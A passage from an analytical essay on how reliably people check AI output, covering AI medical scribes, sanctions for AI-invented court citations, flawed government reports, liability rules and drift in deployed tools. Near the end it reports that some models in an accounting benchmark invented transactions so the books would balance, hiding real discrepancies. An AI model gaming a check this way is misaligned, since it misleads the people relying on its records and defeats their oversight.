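Bala (2026) argues in *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?* that a scribe that is wrong half the time would keep physicians alert, but one that is right 95% of the time tempts them to skim. Bala is an analyst at a medical billing company, but researchers share this worry. According to Medical Economics, Biro and colleagues thought that their physicians might have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were correct. Four of their 18 drafts were wrong (22%), about four times the rate of serious errors at UC Davis. If physicians became less vigilant even at that error rate, they may check the notes of a more accurate scribe less carefully still.

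*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues tried to build trust before introducing errors. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The experiment does not show how much of the drop was due to the ten correct suggestions at the start.

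A lower catch rate does not always mean a worse record. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a reviewer who knows how often the drafts are wrong and weighs the time spent checking against the cost of missing an error. Checking stops being worthwhile once the share of faulty drafts falls below

q† = κ/(c − R)

Here κ is the average time needed to find an error that is present, c is the time someone will lose later if it gets through, and R is the time needed to repair it now. In Lijo's example these are 5, 600 and 10 minutes, so q† is about 0.85%. Above that level, the best checking time is κ × ln(q/q†), where q is the share of drafts with an error. The formulas give these results:

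| Faulty drafts | Checking time per draft | Errors caught | Faulty records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 0.5% |

As the drafts improve, the reviewer spends less time on them and catches a smaller share of their errors, but the record gets no worse. A hospital that buys a more accurate scribe may therefore not get more accurate charts.

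The danger comes when reviewers overestimate the tool's accuracy. Someone who thinks an AI scribe makes errors in 0.5% of drafts will not check at all, and if the true rate is 5%, all of those errors reach the record. Lijo tested this by having an AI reviewer check AI-written briefs against company filings. When Lijo told it the true error rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When he told it the error rate was a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. Human reviewers may behave differently.

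In the model, even a physician with an accurate view of the tool may not have enough reason to check its output, because a missed error mostly harms the patient, while checking takes the physician's time. If the physician counted each missed error as only 100 minutes of trouble, q† would rise to 5.6%. That is slightly above the rate of serious errors at UC Davis, so by this calculation looking for them would not be worth the physician's time.

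Suppose the UC Davis scribe improved until only 1% of drafts, about 75, had a serious error. Physicians would leave 15 of those errors in the record if they still caught 80%, but all 75 if they stopped checking, almost as many as the 80 that careful reviewers missed before the scribe improved.

### Ways to improve review

Specific instructions have some of the best support among the remedies tested on people. Bonner and Majors told some of their auditors that the firm wanted them to get the direction of each change in risk right, and explained why it mattered. Auditors with filled-in forms who received this instruction did about as well as those with blank forms. Earlier attempts with more general instructions had failed. A hospital could ask physicians to compare every medicine and allergy in a note with what the patient told them, since *One note in three* (2026) found that scribes' failures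 cluster in those entries. Warnings can also help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found that warning people about AI errors reduced the AI's influence on their decisions in experiments set in a medical context.

By planting errors, an institution could at least measure how well its reviewers catch them. Raka and colleagues propose planting errors in simulated visits to train new doctors, using errors that are harder to catch as the trainees improve. Trainees would also estimate how many errors they had caught and compare that with the true number. This training seems especially worthwhile because scribes save trainees so much time. In one large study, scribes saved resident physicians 94 minutes of computer work per eight hours of scheduled time, compared with 13 minutes for clinicians overall.

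The planted errors have to be realistic, because deleting an absurd sentence, such as one about spying squirrels, proves only that a police officer looked at the page. Correcting a plausible but wrong dose is much stronger evidence that a physician checked the details. A clinic would also need many planted errors. If a physician catches 15 of 20, the estimated catch rate is 75%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. In live use, the software must remove any missed planted errors before they enter the chart.

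Linking each statement to its place in the transcript makes errors quicker to find. In Lijo's model, halving the search time from 5 minutes to 2.5 would also halve the share of faulty records, to 0.42%. This is only a prediction, but it agrees with evidence in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. According to the same review, showing the AI's reasons for its answer does not reliably help and sometimes increases trust in wrong answers. A link is safer because it leads to what the patient said, but it helps only if the physician follows it. Links also don't help physicians find omissions, the most common problem at UC Davis, because there is no statement to link.

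Shorter drafts would save reading time. In simulations cited by *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note, or 90 minutes a day for someone who sees 20 patients. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* describes a Dartmouth study of 146,000 patient messages in which AI replies were often too long and contained irrelevant or inaccurate details. Because short drafts may omit more, a hospital should count omissions before and after shortening them.

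A second reader could catch some of the errors the first one misses, and another AI costs much less than another physician. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. Litvak did not count false alarms, which tend to increase as more systems are added.

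AI checkers have the same weakness with clinical notes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built 500 pairs of notes that differed by a single error. When the error was something added or altered, AI checkers scored the faulty note below the correct one 79% to 94% of the time. When it was an omission, they did so 50% to 63% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Physicians may be a useful complement, since those in a planted-error study by Biro and colleagues caught omissions about as often as other errors.

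The AI checkers did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive version of this method flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. UC Davis physicians would leave 80 serious errors if they caught 80%. If the method did equally well there, and the errors physicians miss are no harder for it to find, it would find about 30 of those 80 and raise roughly 440 false alarms, or 14 per physician over the two months, which seems worthwhile.

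## Do penalties stop people from certifying what they have not checked?

A penalty can give signers more reason to check a draft by making them bear some of the harm that a missed error does to others. If penalties work well enough, existing duties might be enough. Court filings are the best place to test this because lawyers have long had a duty to check their papers, anyone can prove that a cited case does not exist, and judges usually impose sanctions in public.

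### From one famous case to more than two thousand

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers defended their client's injury claim against an airline by citing at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When challenged, they submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to each judge named on a fake opinion.

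Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, started this database in April 2025. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. It grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). It had 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026.

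The number of new cases is falling. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200.

Some of this fall may disappear as late cases come in. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026, but the database held only 690 in mid-December 2025. If the quarterly figures go by the date of each decision, Charlotin has since added about 250 older cases, and the counts for recent quarters will probably grow too.

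The total also includes both lawyers and people who represent themselves. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted in Willison (2025), found that people representing themselves account for most of the US cases. They have no licence to lose and may never have heard of *Mata*. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts 14 US decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October 10.

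### What lawyers have paid

Fines are usually small. Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, collected 50 federal cases and found fines of $250 to $7,500 on individual lawyers. In January 2026, a Philadelphia judge ordered one lawyer to pay $4,000 to a legal charity and another to share his firm's new AI policy with a local lawyers' group, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026).

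Having to pay the other side's costs can be a much heavier penalty. In four related cases, a Florida court ordered a lawyer to pay $85,567.75 for the time opponents had spent answering filings that cited invented cases. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ended a case because of false citations and ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to those who had uncovered them. Canada's highest figure so far is C$31,150 in costs, according to an expert in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026).

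Oregon's Court of Appeals charges $500 for each fabricated citation and $1,000 for each fabricated quotation. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* traces these rates to a December 2025 decision. A lawyer who later filed 15 false citations and nine invented quotations therefore faced $16,500, but the court limited the penalty to $10,000 because he had adopted new checking procedures.

In March 2026, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit fined two lawyers $15,000 each for briefs with more than two dozen faulty citations, and made them pay their opponents' legal fees and double costs. The court said smaller fines had not been enough. It did not decide whether AI had produced the citations, because lawyers must read and verify whatever they cite. Both lawyers had disciplinary records and had defied the court's order to explain themselves, so a careless lawyer without that history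 would probably pay less.

Some courts have also removed or banned lawyers. A Massachusetts judge barred a lawyer from the case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. In another case, a judge removed lawyers on both sides after finding that both had used AI (Amir, 2026, *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*). The European Court of Human Rights banned a Romanian lawyer over a submission full of citation mistakes (So, 2026, *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use*).

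### The English High Court's warning

In *Ayinde* (2025), the High Court in London dealt with two cases together. In one, a barrister acting for a homeless man had cited five cases that did not exist, and the court did not accept her explanation. An earlier judge had ordered her and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each. In the other, an £89 million claim against a bank, 18 of the 45 cited authorities did not exist. The client had used AI to research them, and his solicitor had relied on his research.

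The court referred the lawyers to their regulators. It thought the barrister's conduct was serious enough to justify contempt proceedings but decided not to start them, partly because she was very junior and there were questions about her supervision. It also warned that the most serious cases could lead to prosecution for perverting the course of justice, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

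The court concluded that guidance to lawyers was not enough on its own. It told the heads of barristers' chambers and the managing partners of law firms to take practical steps, and said it would check at future hearings whether they had. This puts pressure on the people who control training and deadlines as well as on the signer.

AI-generated false citations continued to appear in Britain after *Ayinde*. The barrister Matthew Lee counted 76 confirmed or suspected cases by early September 2026 (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) and 100 by October 28 (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

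### Why the count does not settle the question

Rodriguez argues that the growing number of cases shows that sanctions have failed to deter lawyers. But the number of recorded cases depends on how many filings AI helped to write, what share of those contain an invented authority, and what share of the invented authorities a court identifies. Only the share of AI-assisted filings that contain an invented authority could show whether lawyers have become more careful.

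The database can grow faster even when the error rate falls. Suppose lawyers file 100,000 AI-assisted papers in one year, 1% contain an invented case, and courts identify 20% of those. The database gains 200 entries. The next year, lawyers file 300,000, 0.5% contain an invented case, and courts identify 30% of those. The database gains 450 entries.

AI use and the detection of invented citations have probably both risen. In a 2025 survey that Rodriguez cites, 54% of lawyers at US private firms used generative AI at work. Courts increasingly expect lawyers to check their opponents' citations. One Minnesota judge found a lawyer's failure to do so "troubling" but imposed no sanction, ABA Journal reports. Charlotin has built software that looks for invented references.

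For the same reasons, the recent fall does not show that deterrence works. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better AI models and tools. If a model invents half as many cases, half as many will reach the court even if lawyers check no more than before. Some errors may also have become harder to spot. A quick search exposes an invented case, but somebody has to read a real case to find that it does not support the argument.

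### What the threat of a fine is worth

A modest fine might not persuade lawyers to check their citations. Suppose a brief cites 20 cases, and checking them takes two hours that the lawyer could otherwise bill at $300 an hour, so checking costs $600. If 5% of unchecked briefs contain an invented case and courts catch half of those, a $5,000 fine costs the lawyer an average of $125 per unchecked brief (0.05 × 0.5 × $5,000). Checking would save the lawyer money only if the total loss from being caught, including the other side's fees and any lost clients, exceeded $24,000. If better models reduced the 5% to 1%, that threshold would rise to $120,000.

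ComplexDiscovery suggests a different calculation. A firm would count every citation and quotation in a brief, add up the fines under Oregon's schedule as if all of them were fake, and compare the total with the cost of checking. This overstates the financial benefit of checking, because most of the citations will be real and a court may not notice the fake ones.

Few lawyers do this calculation. The lawyers in *Mata* had not realised that ChatGPT could invent cases, and a penalty cannot deter someone who doesn't know there is a risk. By 2026, it is hard to believe a lawyer who claims not to have known. Many lawyers also check because they want to win. Rodriguez points out about *Mata* that a client whose brief relies on invented law loses the chance to make a real argument.

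US procedure further reduces the threat of penalties. An opponent who wants sanctions under Rule 11 must normally first give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw the offending filing. Rodriguez would abolish this grace period for filings that cite invented authorities and let judges order more compensation for the other side. These changes would make carelessness more expensive, but ending the grace period would also remove a reason to correct the record quickly.

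*After the Hallucination* (Feldman, 2026) reviewed 100 recent US cases and found that serious consequences were much less common when lawyers promptly admitted their mistake, and more common when they shifted blame or repeated the mistake. Owning up does seem to help, though the lawyers who did so may also have made less serious mistakes. Leniency gives lawyers a reason to be honest once caught, but not a reason to check before filing.

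Being caught does not always make people careful. The legal-writing expert Bryan Garner thinks that a lawyer who has paid a sanction is unlikely to skip citation checks again, which is plausible, but there are exceptions. In one case described in NYSBA's *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era*, the offending side submitted more than half of its invented cases after it knew about the problem. Masnick (2026) reports in *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* that lawyers for an American campaign group replaced a brief containing fake cases with a "corrected" one that contained more of them.

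### Data that would settle it

Researchers could draw a random sample of filings from each year, use software to look up every citation, and have a lawyer examine those it cannot find. This would measure the share of all filings that cite an invented authority, whether or not a judge had noticed. If the share fell from 0.5% to 0.25%, samples of 10,000 filings a year would contain about 50 and then 25 such filings, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Samples of 1,000 a year would contain about five and then two or three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

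They would also need to know how many of the sampled filings were written with AI help, perhaps from a confidential survey, and how often the tools invented cases. They could roughly estimate how often the tools did so by running each year's popular tools on the same research questions. If the tools invented 60% fewer cases and fake cases in AI-assisted filings also fell by 60%, lawyers had probably not become better at checking.

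Another test is to compare courts. If Oregon's price list works, invented citations should have fallen faster there after December 2025 than in neighbouring states, where lawyers have much the same tools. Sanctions so far have not stopped lawyers from filing invented cases, but we would need studies like these to estimate how many more they would have filed otherwise.

### Reports that governments bought or issued

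An opposing lawyer has a reason to look for invented cases in a court filing, but a government report usually has no opponent before publication, so the official who accepts it may be the last person to check it.

Deloitte charged Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations A$440,000 for a 2025 report on the system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The department accepted and published the report. Academics then found references to works that did not exist, and the *Australian Financial Review* reported in August that Deloitte was suspected of using AI. Deloitte confirmed that AI had caused errors in the footnotes and reference list, issued a corrected version and refunded part of the fee, according to Rest of World.

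In Canada, the government of Newfoundland and Labrador accepted a Deloitte report on the province's shortage of doctors and nurses. The 526-page report cost more than a million dollars. A news outlet, *The Independent*, later found false citations in it, some of which attached the names of real researchers to studies they had never written (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*). Deloitte corrected the report, and the province now makes bidders for its contracts disclose how they plan to use AI.

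The role of AI is less certain in Wellington, New Zealand, where the city council's chief executive commissioned a staffing review from Deloitte for NZ$435,000. The review, released in November 2025, concluded that the council had 330 more staff than it needed. RNZ's *Mayor says 'large chunks' of Wellington council Deloitte report written by AI* (2026) reports that Deloitte had counted some employees twice by including vacant roles. NEWS WIRE's *Wellington mayor says large chunks of the $435,000 Deloitte staffing report* (2026) reports that council papers also revealed a $21.5 million overstatement. The claim that AI wrote much of the review comes from the mayor, who did not say which parts. The fine print warned readers not to base decisions on the review, and by early September 2026 Deloitte had not offered a refund (Cross, 2026, *Wellington Council's $435K Deloitte Report Had AI Writing*).

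Governments have made similar mistakes in their own documents:

- **South Africa.** The Cabinet had approved a draft national AI policy, according to Steyn, in *AI Hallucinations Have Moved From the Chatbot to the Cabinet Room*. A civil rights group identified at least six invented sources among the 67 listed, and Charlotin's software flagged at least four (Techdirt's *South Africa Used AI To Write Its Now Withdrawn AI Policy*). The government withdrew the draft 17 days after publication. The minister admitted that his department had missed the false references, as Semafor's *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources* (2026) reports, and promised consequences for those responsible.
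- **United States.** The White House released a report on children's health in May 2025 that cited studies nobody had written. Journalists found the errors, including web addresses with a marker that often indicates ChatGPT. The White House blamed "formatting issues" and replaced the report within hours.
- **European Union.** ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published two threat reports with invented sources. Researchers at a German university found that 26 of the 492 footnotes in one of them were wrong. The agency admitted the errors.

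Apart from the Wellington review, outsiders exposed the errors in all of these documents, after somebody in government had approved them. The known financial penalty was a partial refund in Australia, small for a firm of Deloitte's size. The officials who approved the documents mostly suffered embarrassment. Few governments seem to require a named official to certify that the references in a report exist, so it can be hard to say who should be penalized.

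Deloitte's embarrassment did not stop every other firm from making the same mistake. In June 2026, KPMG withdrew a report praising the benefits of AI because it appeared to contain many hallucinations, according to The Irish Times' *KPMG the latest firm to be caught out using AI* (2026). As with court filings, nobody knows how many firms became more careful and so never made the news.

### Who pays for a false clinical note

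The malpractice threat to physicians who use AI scribes is still mostly theoretical. Healthcare Dive reports that there are no public cases tied to the tools, although such cases can take years to emerge and many settle privately. Lawyers expect the physician who signed the note to be the main target.

A US hospital is usually liable for the negligence of physicians it employs. It might also be liable for its own mistakes, such as buying an AI scribe without testing it or leaving physicians no time to check its notes. In a study that Healthcare Dive describes, graders scored notes from 11 commercial AI scribes below those of 18 human clinicians in all ten areas of quality they assessed. A hospital that ignored such results would find it harder to argue it had chosen its scribe carefully.

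Software vendors commonly protect themselves with contracts that require the customer to review the output and limit the vendor's liability to the fees paid over some period, often a year. Suppose a hospital pays $200,000 a year for an AI scribe, the contract limits liability to one year's fees, and a false allergy entry leads to a $1 million settlement. Even if the vendor was entirely to blame, the hospital and its insurers could recover no more than $200,000 from it. The limit does not bind the patient, who never signed the contract. But a patient who sues the vendor directly may have to prove that the scribe was defective, and courts have not settled how product liability applies to this kind of software.

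Malpractice insurance weakens the threat to the physician because the insurer normally pays the damages, though the physician still faces the stress of a lawsuit, possible discipline and perhaps a higher premium. Paying the damages gives insurers their own reason to make physicians careful. The Texas Medical Liability Trust, a malpractice insurer, warns that physicians who get used to a scribe may approve notes without reviewing them critically or assume that the scribe captured everything important. Other experts advise hospitals to choose scribes centrally, have physicians review notes while they still remember the visit, and keep auditing the notes after the initial trial.

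An insurer could do more than give advice. It sees claims from thousands of physicians, so it might notice a dangerous AI scribe before any hospital did. It could charge clinics more for using that scribe, or refuse to cover notes without regular audits. But it needs claims to set such prices, and few seem to have been filed so far.

### Who pays for a faulty audit

No audit regulator appears to have publicly fined a firm for relying on faulty AI output. But the general rules on poor audits already apply, and penalties under them are far heavier for the firm than for the partner. In a 2023 case that did not involve AI, the FRC fined KPMG £21 million over its audits of Carillion, a construction company that had collapsed in 2018, and fined the lead partner £350,000.

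When an audit uses AI, it makes sense for the firm to pay the most, because the firm chooses the tool, tests it and sets the partner's workload. The delay is a weakness, because if a penalty arrives five years after an audit, the firm will have replaced the tool several times and some of the people who approved it will have left.

### Who can prevent the error most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should try to reduce the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to make whoever can prevent an accident most cheaply pay for the accident if it happens. That party then has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it avoids, and no reason to take more expensive ones.

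The lawyer who files a document is a strong candidate for being responsible for catching invented citations in it, because looking up a case takes a few minutes and requires no knowledge of how the AI tool works. If the lawyer does not do it, the opponent and the judge both have to. In one case, a court approved payment for more than 250 hours of lawyers' work connected with filings that contained fictitious citations.

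A legal software vendor may be able to check citations for even less money, since it can build a search for each cited case into its product once and spread the cost over all its customers. But AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that chatbots were the most common source of hallucinations in filings. A general chatbot may lack the access to a complete legal database that the lawyer usually has.

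The answer changes when the signer cannot easily check the output or see how the tool works. Suppose an update makes an AI scribe invent a dose in one of every 1,000 notes. Clinics use it for a million notes a year, and the 1,000 resulting errors cause an average of $2,000 in harm each, or $2 million in total. If physicians spent an extra minute checking the doses in every note, it would take nearly 17,000 hours. At $150 an hour, that would cost $2.5 million, more than the harm prevented even if they caught every error. The vendor could perhaps have found the fault before release with $100,000 of testing.

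In this example, making physicians liable would achieve little. They would either ignore the risk, because checking is not worth the cost, or spend more on checking than the errors would have cost. Making the vendor liable would give it a reason to run the test.

Better information could again make the physician the one who can check with the least effort. If the vendor announced that the update sometimes invented doses for children under two, physicians could check only the notes for those children. But vendors have a commercial reason to play down their tools' faults. beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) reports Charlotin's finding that most legal software vendors had overclaimed about hallucinations and later backtracked. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which specialist legal research tools hallucinated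 in 17% to 33% of tests. Those figures are for older versions, but the lawyers using those versions had little way of measuring the rate themselves.

Vendor liability has drawbacks too. If the vendor paid for every error, physicians would have less reason to delete a false diagnosis they could spot in seconds. The vendor might also make its scribe leave out anything uncertain, which would reduce hallucinations but increase omissions. The vendor also cannot control whether a clinic gives physicians time to read the notes.

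Dividing liability according to the type of error would be better. The physician would be liable for statements that anyone at the visit should recognise as false, and the vendor for faults that reasonable testing would have found. The hospital would be liable for choosing a poor scribe or leaving too little time for review. It is also best placed to negotiate updates and liability limits with the vendor, which a single physician can rarely do. A court could divide liability this way only if the clinic kept the scribe's original text and a record of which version wrote it.

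Developers may also have to pay when the person using the tool cannot. In March 2026, the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI after a woman whose claim it had settled used ChatGPT to write 21 motions, according to ComplexDiscovery. Nippon Life puts its legal costs at about $300,000, far more than most people who represent themselves could pay. OpenAI says the case has no merit. If Nippon Life won, developers would have a strong reason to stop chatbots from drafting hopeless motions, but they might also restrict the legal help that chatbots now give people who cannot afford a lawyer.

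## Does a tool that passed its tests stay reliable in use?

If signers miss many errors and nobody knows how much penalties help, an institution has to rely more on its tests of the tool. A test covers a few hundred or a few thousand cases at one point in time. The tool may then handle millions of cases over several years, and its error rate may drift, meaning that it changes because the tool, its inputs or its users have changed. Even without drift, a tool can do worse than its test suggested if the test covered one step and the real work takes many. There is fairly good evidence on the effects of new inputs and long tasks, but much less on the effects of updates to the tool or changes in its users.

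### One job described on two forms

In *A Large Scale, High Quality U.S. Occupational Database*, Beckhusen, Bryant and colleagues (2024) matched the job descriptions some Americans gave in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey with those on their tax returns, to see whether tax returns could supply occupation data for nearly everyone. They used BERT, an early open language model, to build a tool that assigns one of 565 occupation codes. Its codes matched the bureau's expert-reviewed codes 81% of the time when it used the survey answers, but only 42% of the time when it used the tax returns.

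The tax returns give the coder much less information than the survey does. The survey has two questions about a person's occupation, including their duties, and three about the employer's business, as a Census presentation published by the National Academies shows. The tax form has one small box. According to an abstract of *A Large Scale, High Quality U.S. Occupational Database*, the answers there are much shorter, follow no standard and go through minimal validation. There is no follow-up question, so someone who writes "manager" could run a restaurant, a warehouse or a bank branch.

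Some of the fall comes from the test data rather than the coder. The "correct" code always came from the survey answer, and only about half of the paired answers were similar in meaning. If someone changed jobs between the two forms, the coder could code the tax answer correctly and still be scored as wrong. The researchers also appear to have fitted a separate version of the coder to each form. If so, the tax version had already been trained on tax answers, and more training could not recover details that people never wrote down.

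If an office tested such a coder only on survey answers and then ran it on a million tax returns, it would expect about 190,000 wrong codes but get at least 580,000.

A program that nobody alters can also get worse because its inputs change, even if the form stays the same. Lynda Laughlin of the Census Bureau, whom Gerard quotes, said that the bureau's previous automatic coder "performed less well over time as language evolved" and as people gave poorer answers.

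An office can detect a loss of accuracy by having experts code a random sample of current answers. If an expert codes 20 answers an hour, a sample of 400 takes 20 hours, and the office can use the same sample to correct its totals. With little extra work, it can also track the share of answers that the tool sends to clerks because its confidence is low. A sudden rise suggests that the answers have changed, but this check misses any new kind of answer that the tool gets wrong with high confidence.

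### Scribes in noisy rooms

Ashok Reddy and colleagues ran the study mentioned earlier, in which notes from 11 AI scribes scored below those of 18 clinicians. They ran it for the US Veterans Health Administration, using recordings of five simulated primary care visits, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). Thirty raters scored the notes out of 50 without knowing their source. Two of the visits included accented speech, one had background noise, and in another the patient and clinician wore masks, NEJM Clinician reports.

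The clinicians' notes scored higher in all five cases. epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026) gives the average scores for three of them:

| Visit | Clinicians | AI scribes |
|---|---|---|
| Back pain, with background noise | 43.8 | 20.3 |
| Chest pain | 42.2 | 34.8 |
| Heart failure care | 38.4 | 32.8 |

The clinicians worked from the same noisy recording and still got their best score of the three visits. But the noisy visit was the only one about back pain, so the study cannot separate the effect of the noise from the effect of the complaint. The results are also averages over 11 products. Contracts prevented the researchers from interpreting the results for specific vendors, Federal Practitioner reports, so a hospital cannot learn from the study whether its own scribe works well in noise.

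In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of noise by adding it to copies of 272 recordings of simulated visits, then running the originals and the noisy copies through the same speech recogniser and language model. Another model compared each resulting note with a list of facts that physicians had checked. It rated a note unsafe if the note contained at least one major error that could plausibly increase the risk to the patient.

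With the clean recordings, 37 of the 272 notes were unsafe (13.6%). Mild steady noise, like that in an office or near traffic, doubled the number to 74 (27.2%). Mild background speech raised it to 182 (66.9%).

The steady noise raised the rate of word errors only from 16.5% to 17.3%, so a clinic that monitored only the accuracy of its transcripts would have noticed almost no change. But some of the affected words mattered a great deal. In one example, a patient said they didn't see a circular rash, and the recogniser dropped the "don't". In another, a patient could climb "3 or 4 flights of stairs" before feeling breathless, but this became three or four steps.

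Jiang and colleagues tested a research system, and a commercial scribe may be much better at filtering out a conversation in the corridor. But their test is easy to copy, and a supplier could run it on its own scribe before a hospital buys the product.

AI scribes can also produce inaccurate notes when an interpreter makes mistakes or when people discuss someone other than the patient. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, researchers scripted interpreter mistakes into simulated visits, and more than half of those mistakes appeared in the notes from two vendors' scribes. A physician who doesn't speak the patient's language would probably miss them too. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* described scribes attributing other people's information to the patient. One draft recorded a spouse's transplant as the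 patient's. Another included a discussion of chemotherapy orders because a nurse had come in to talk about someone else.

An AI scribe can also do well in one setting and worse in another. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a study of 710 emergency visits, found that an AI scribe's notes were about as good as human scribes' notes for adults but worse for children. In an outpatient trial, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, AI notes scored slightly higher than clinicians' notes (37.1 against 34.6 out of 40), and were more thorough but slightly less accurate. That comparison used only 18 pairs of notes, but it is a reason not to assume the Veterans' results hold in every clinic.

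A hospital needs to sample notes from each setting separately. Suppose it checks 50 notes from each of four settings: interpreted visits, children's visits, noisy wards and ordinary clinics. If a physician needs ten minutes to compare a note with its recording, checking all 200 takes about 33 hours and costs $5,000 at $150 an hour. With samples of this size, the hospital would detect that one setting had three times the error rate of another, but not a difference of a few percentage points.

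### When the supplier changes the model

*One note in three* tested three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations and found at least one confirmed failure in 31% of the 565 notes. None of the products provided a version number, so the paper could record only when the notes were collected, mostly in August 2026 and the rest in June. Since such products update continuously, a hospital that tested a scribe in June may not know whether it is still using the same version in August.

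There is little direct evidence on how often an update makes a tool worse. An update that raises an AI scribe's average quality can still change the kinds of errors the scribe makes. If the scribe omits less but invents more, physicians who have learned to look for omissions may miss the invented details.

An organisation can detect a bad update by rerunning the tool on a fixed set of cases, as ONS plans to do with Survey Assist whenever its model changes. A hospital that doesn't hear about updates would have to do this on a schedule, perhaps monthly. It can reuse the recordings, but it has to play them to an audio-based scribe in real time, so 100 recordings of 15 minutes each take 25 hours of unattended playback. AI can do the first review of the notes cheaply. In *One note in three*, the model fees came to about $530 for all 565 notes, or less than a dollar each. That excludes the cost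 of staff time, physicians' checks on samples of the results, and the privacy agreements a hospital would need before sending real patients' notes to a model provider.

The hospital also has to keep the reviewer the same. When the researchers gave the same model a more lenient instruction for reviewing the same notes, the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9% to 79%. If the hospital's AI reviewer changes between two monthly tests, the scribe may seem to have got worse when only the reviewer has changed. The hospital can solve this by keeping the old notes and having the new reviewer score them again.

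Small test sets will miss modest changes in a tool's failure rate. In *One note in three*, 115 notes, a fifth of the total, gave an estimated failure rate with a margin of error from 20.5% to 36.6%. Running the same recordings through the old and new versions makes the comparison more sensitive, because differences between patients no longer affect it.

### Small errors that grow over a year of accounts

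Closing a company's books means recording the month's transactions, matching them to bank statements and other documents, and setting the balances that the next month starts from. In 2025, the New York research team Penrose Labs ran a test called AccountingBench, in which language models closed a real software company's books month by month, using a year of its data. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) reports that the best models' balances were typically within 1% of those of human accountants after the first month. Later in the year, balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars.

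A 1% error each month, always in the same direction, would add up to only about 12% over a year, so the errors must have been larger in later months than in the first. The models sometimes recorded a transaction before correctly interpreting the documents, and then had difficulty correcting it. The next month began from a wrong balance, so genuine transactions no longer fitted the accounts. The models' work became confused, and they stopped trying to fix the accounts and made further errors.

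Some models also forced the accounts to balance by inventing transactions. Suppose the books show $100,000 in the bank, but the bank statement shows $98,000. An accountant would look for the missing $2,000, which might be a payment that nobody recorded. Inventing a $2,000 expense also makes the two figures agree, but it hides the discrepancy that would have led to the real cause. A model that did this would still pass a test that checked only whether the accounts balanced.

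These results are now out of date, as are those of *FinMaster* (2025), in which the accuracy of models such as GPT-4o-mini fell from over 90% on basic financial tasks to 40% on tasks with many steps. Current models are much better at single steps. When the accounting software company Digits had models and outsourced accountants classify the same 2,000 transactions, five general-purpose models beat the accountants. Digits had an interest in the result because it also entered its own product, which came first.

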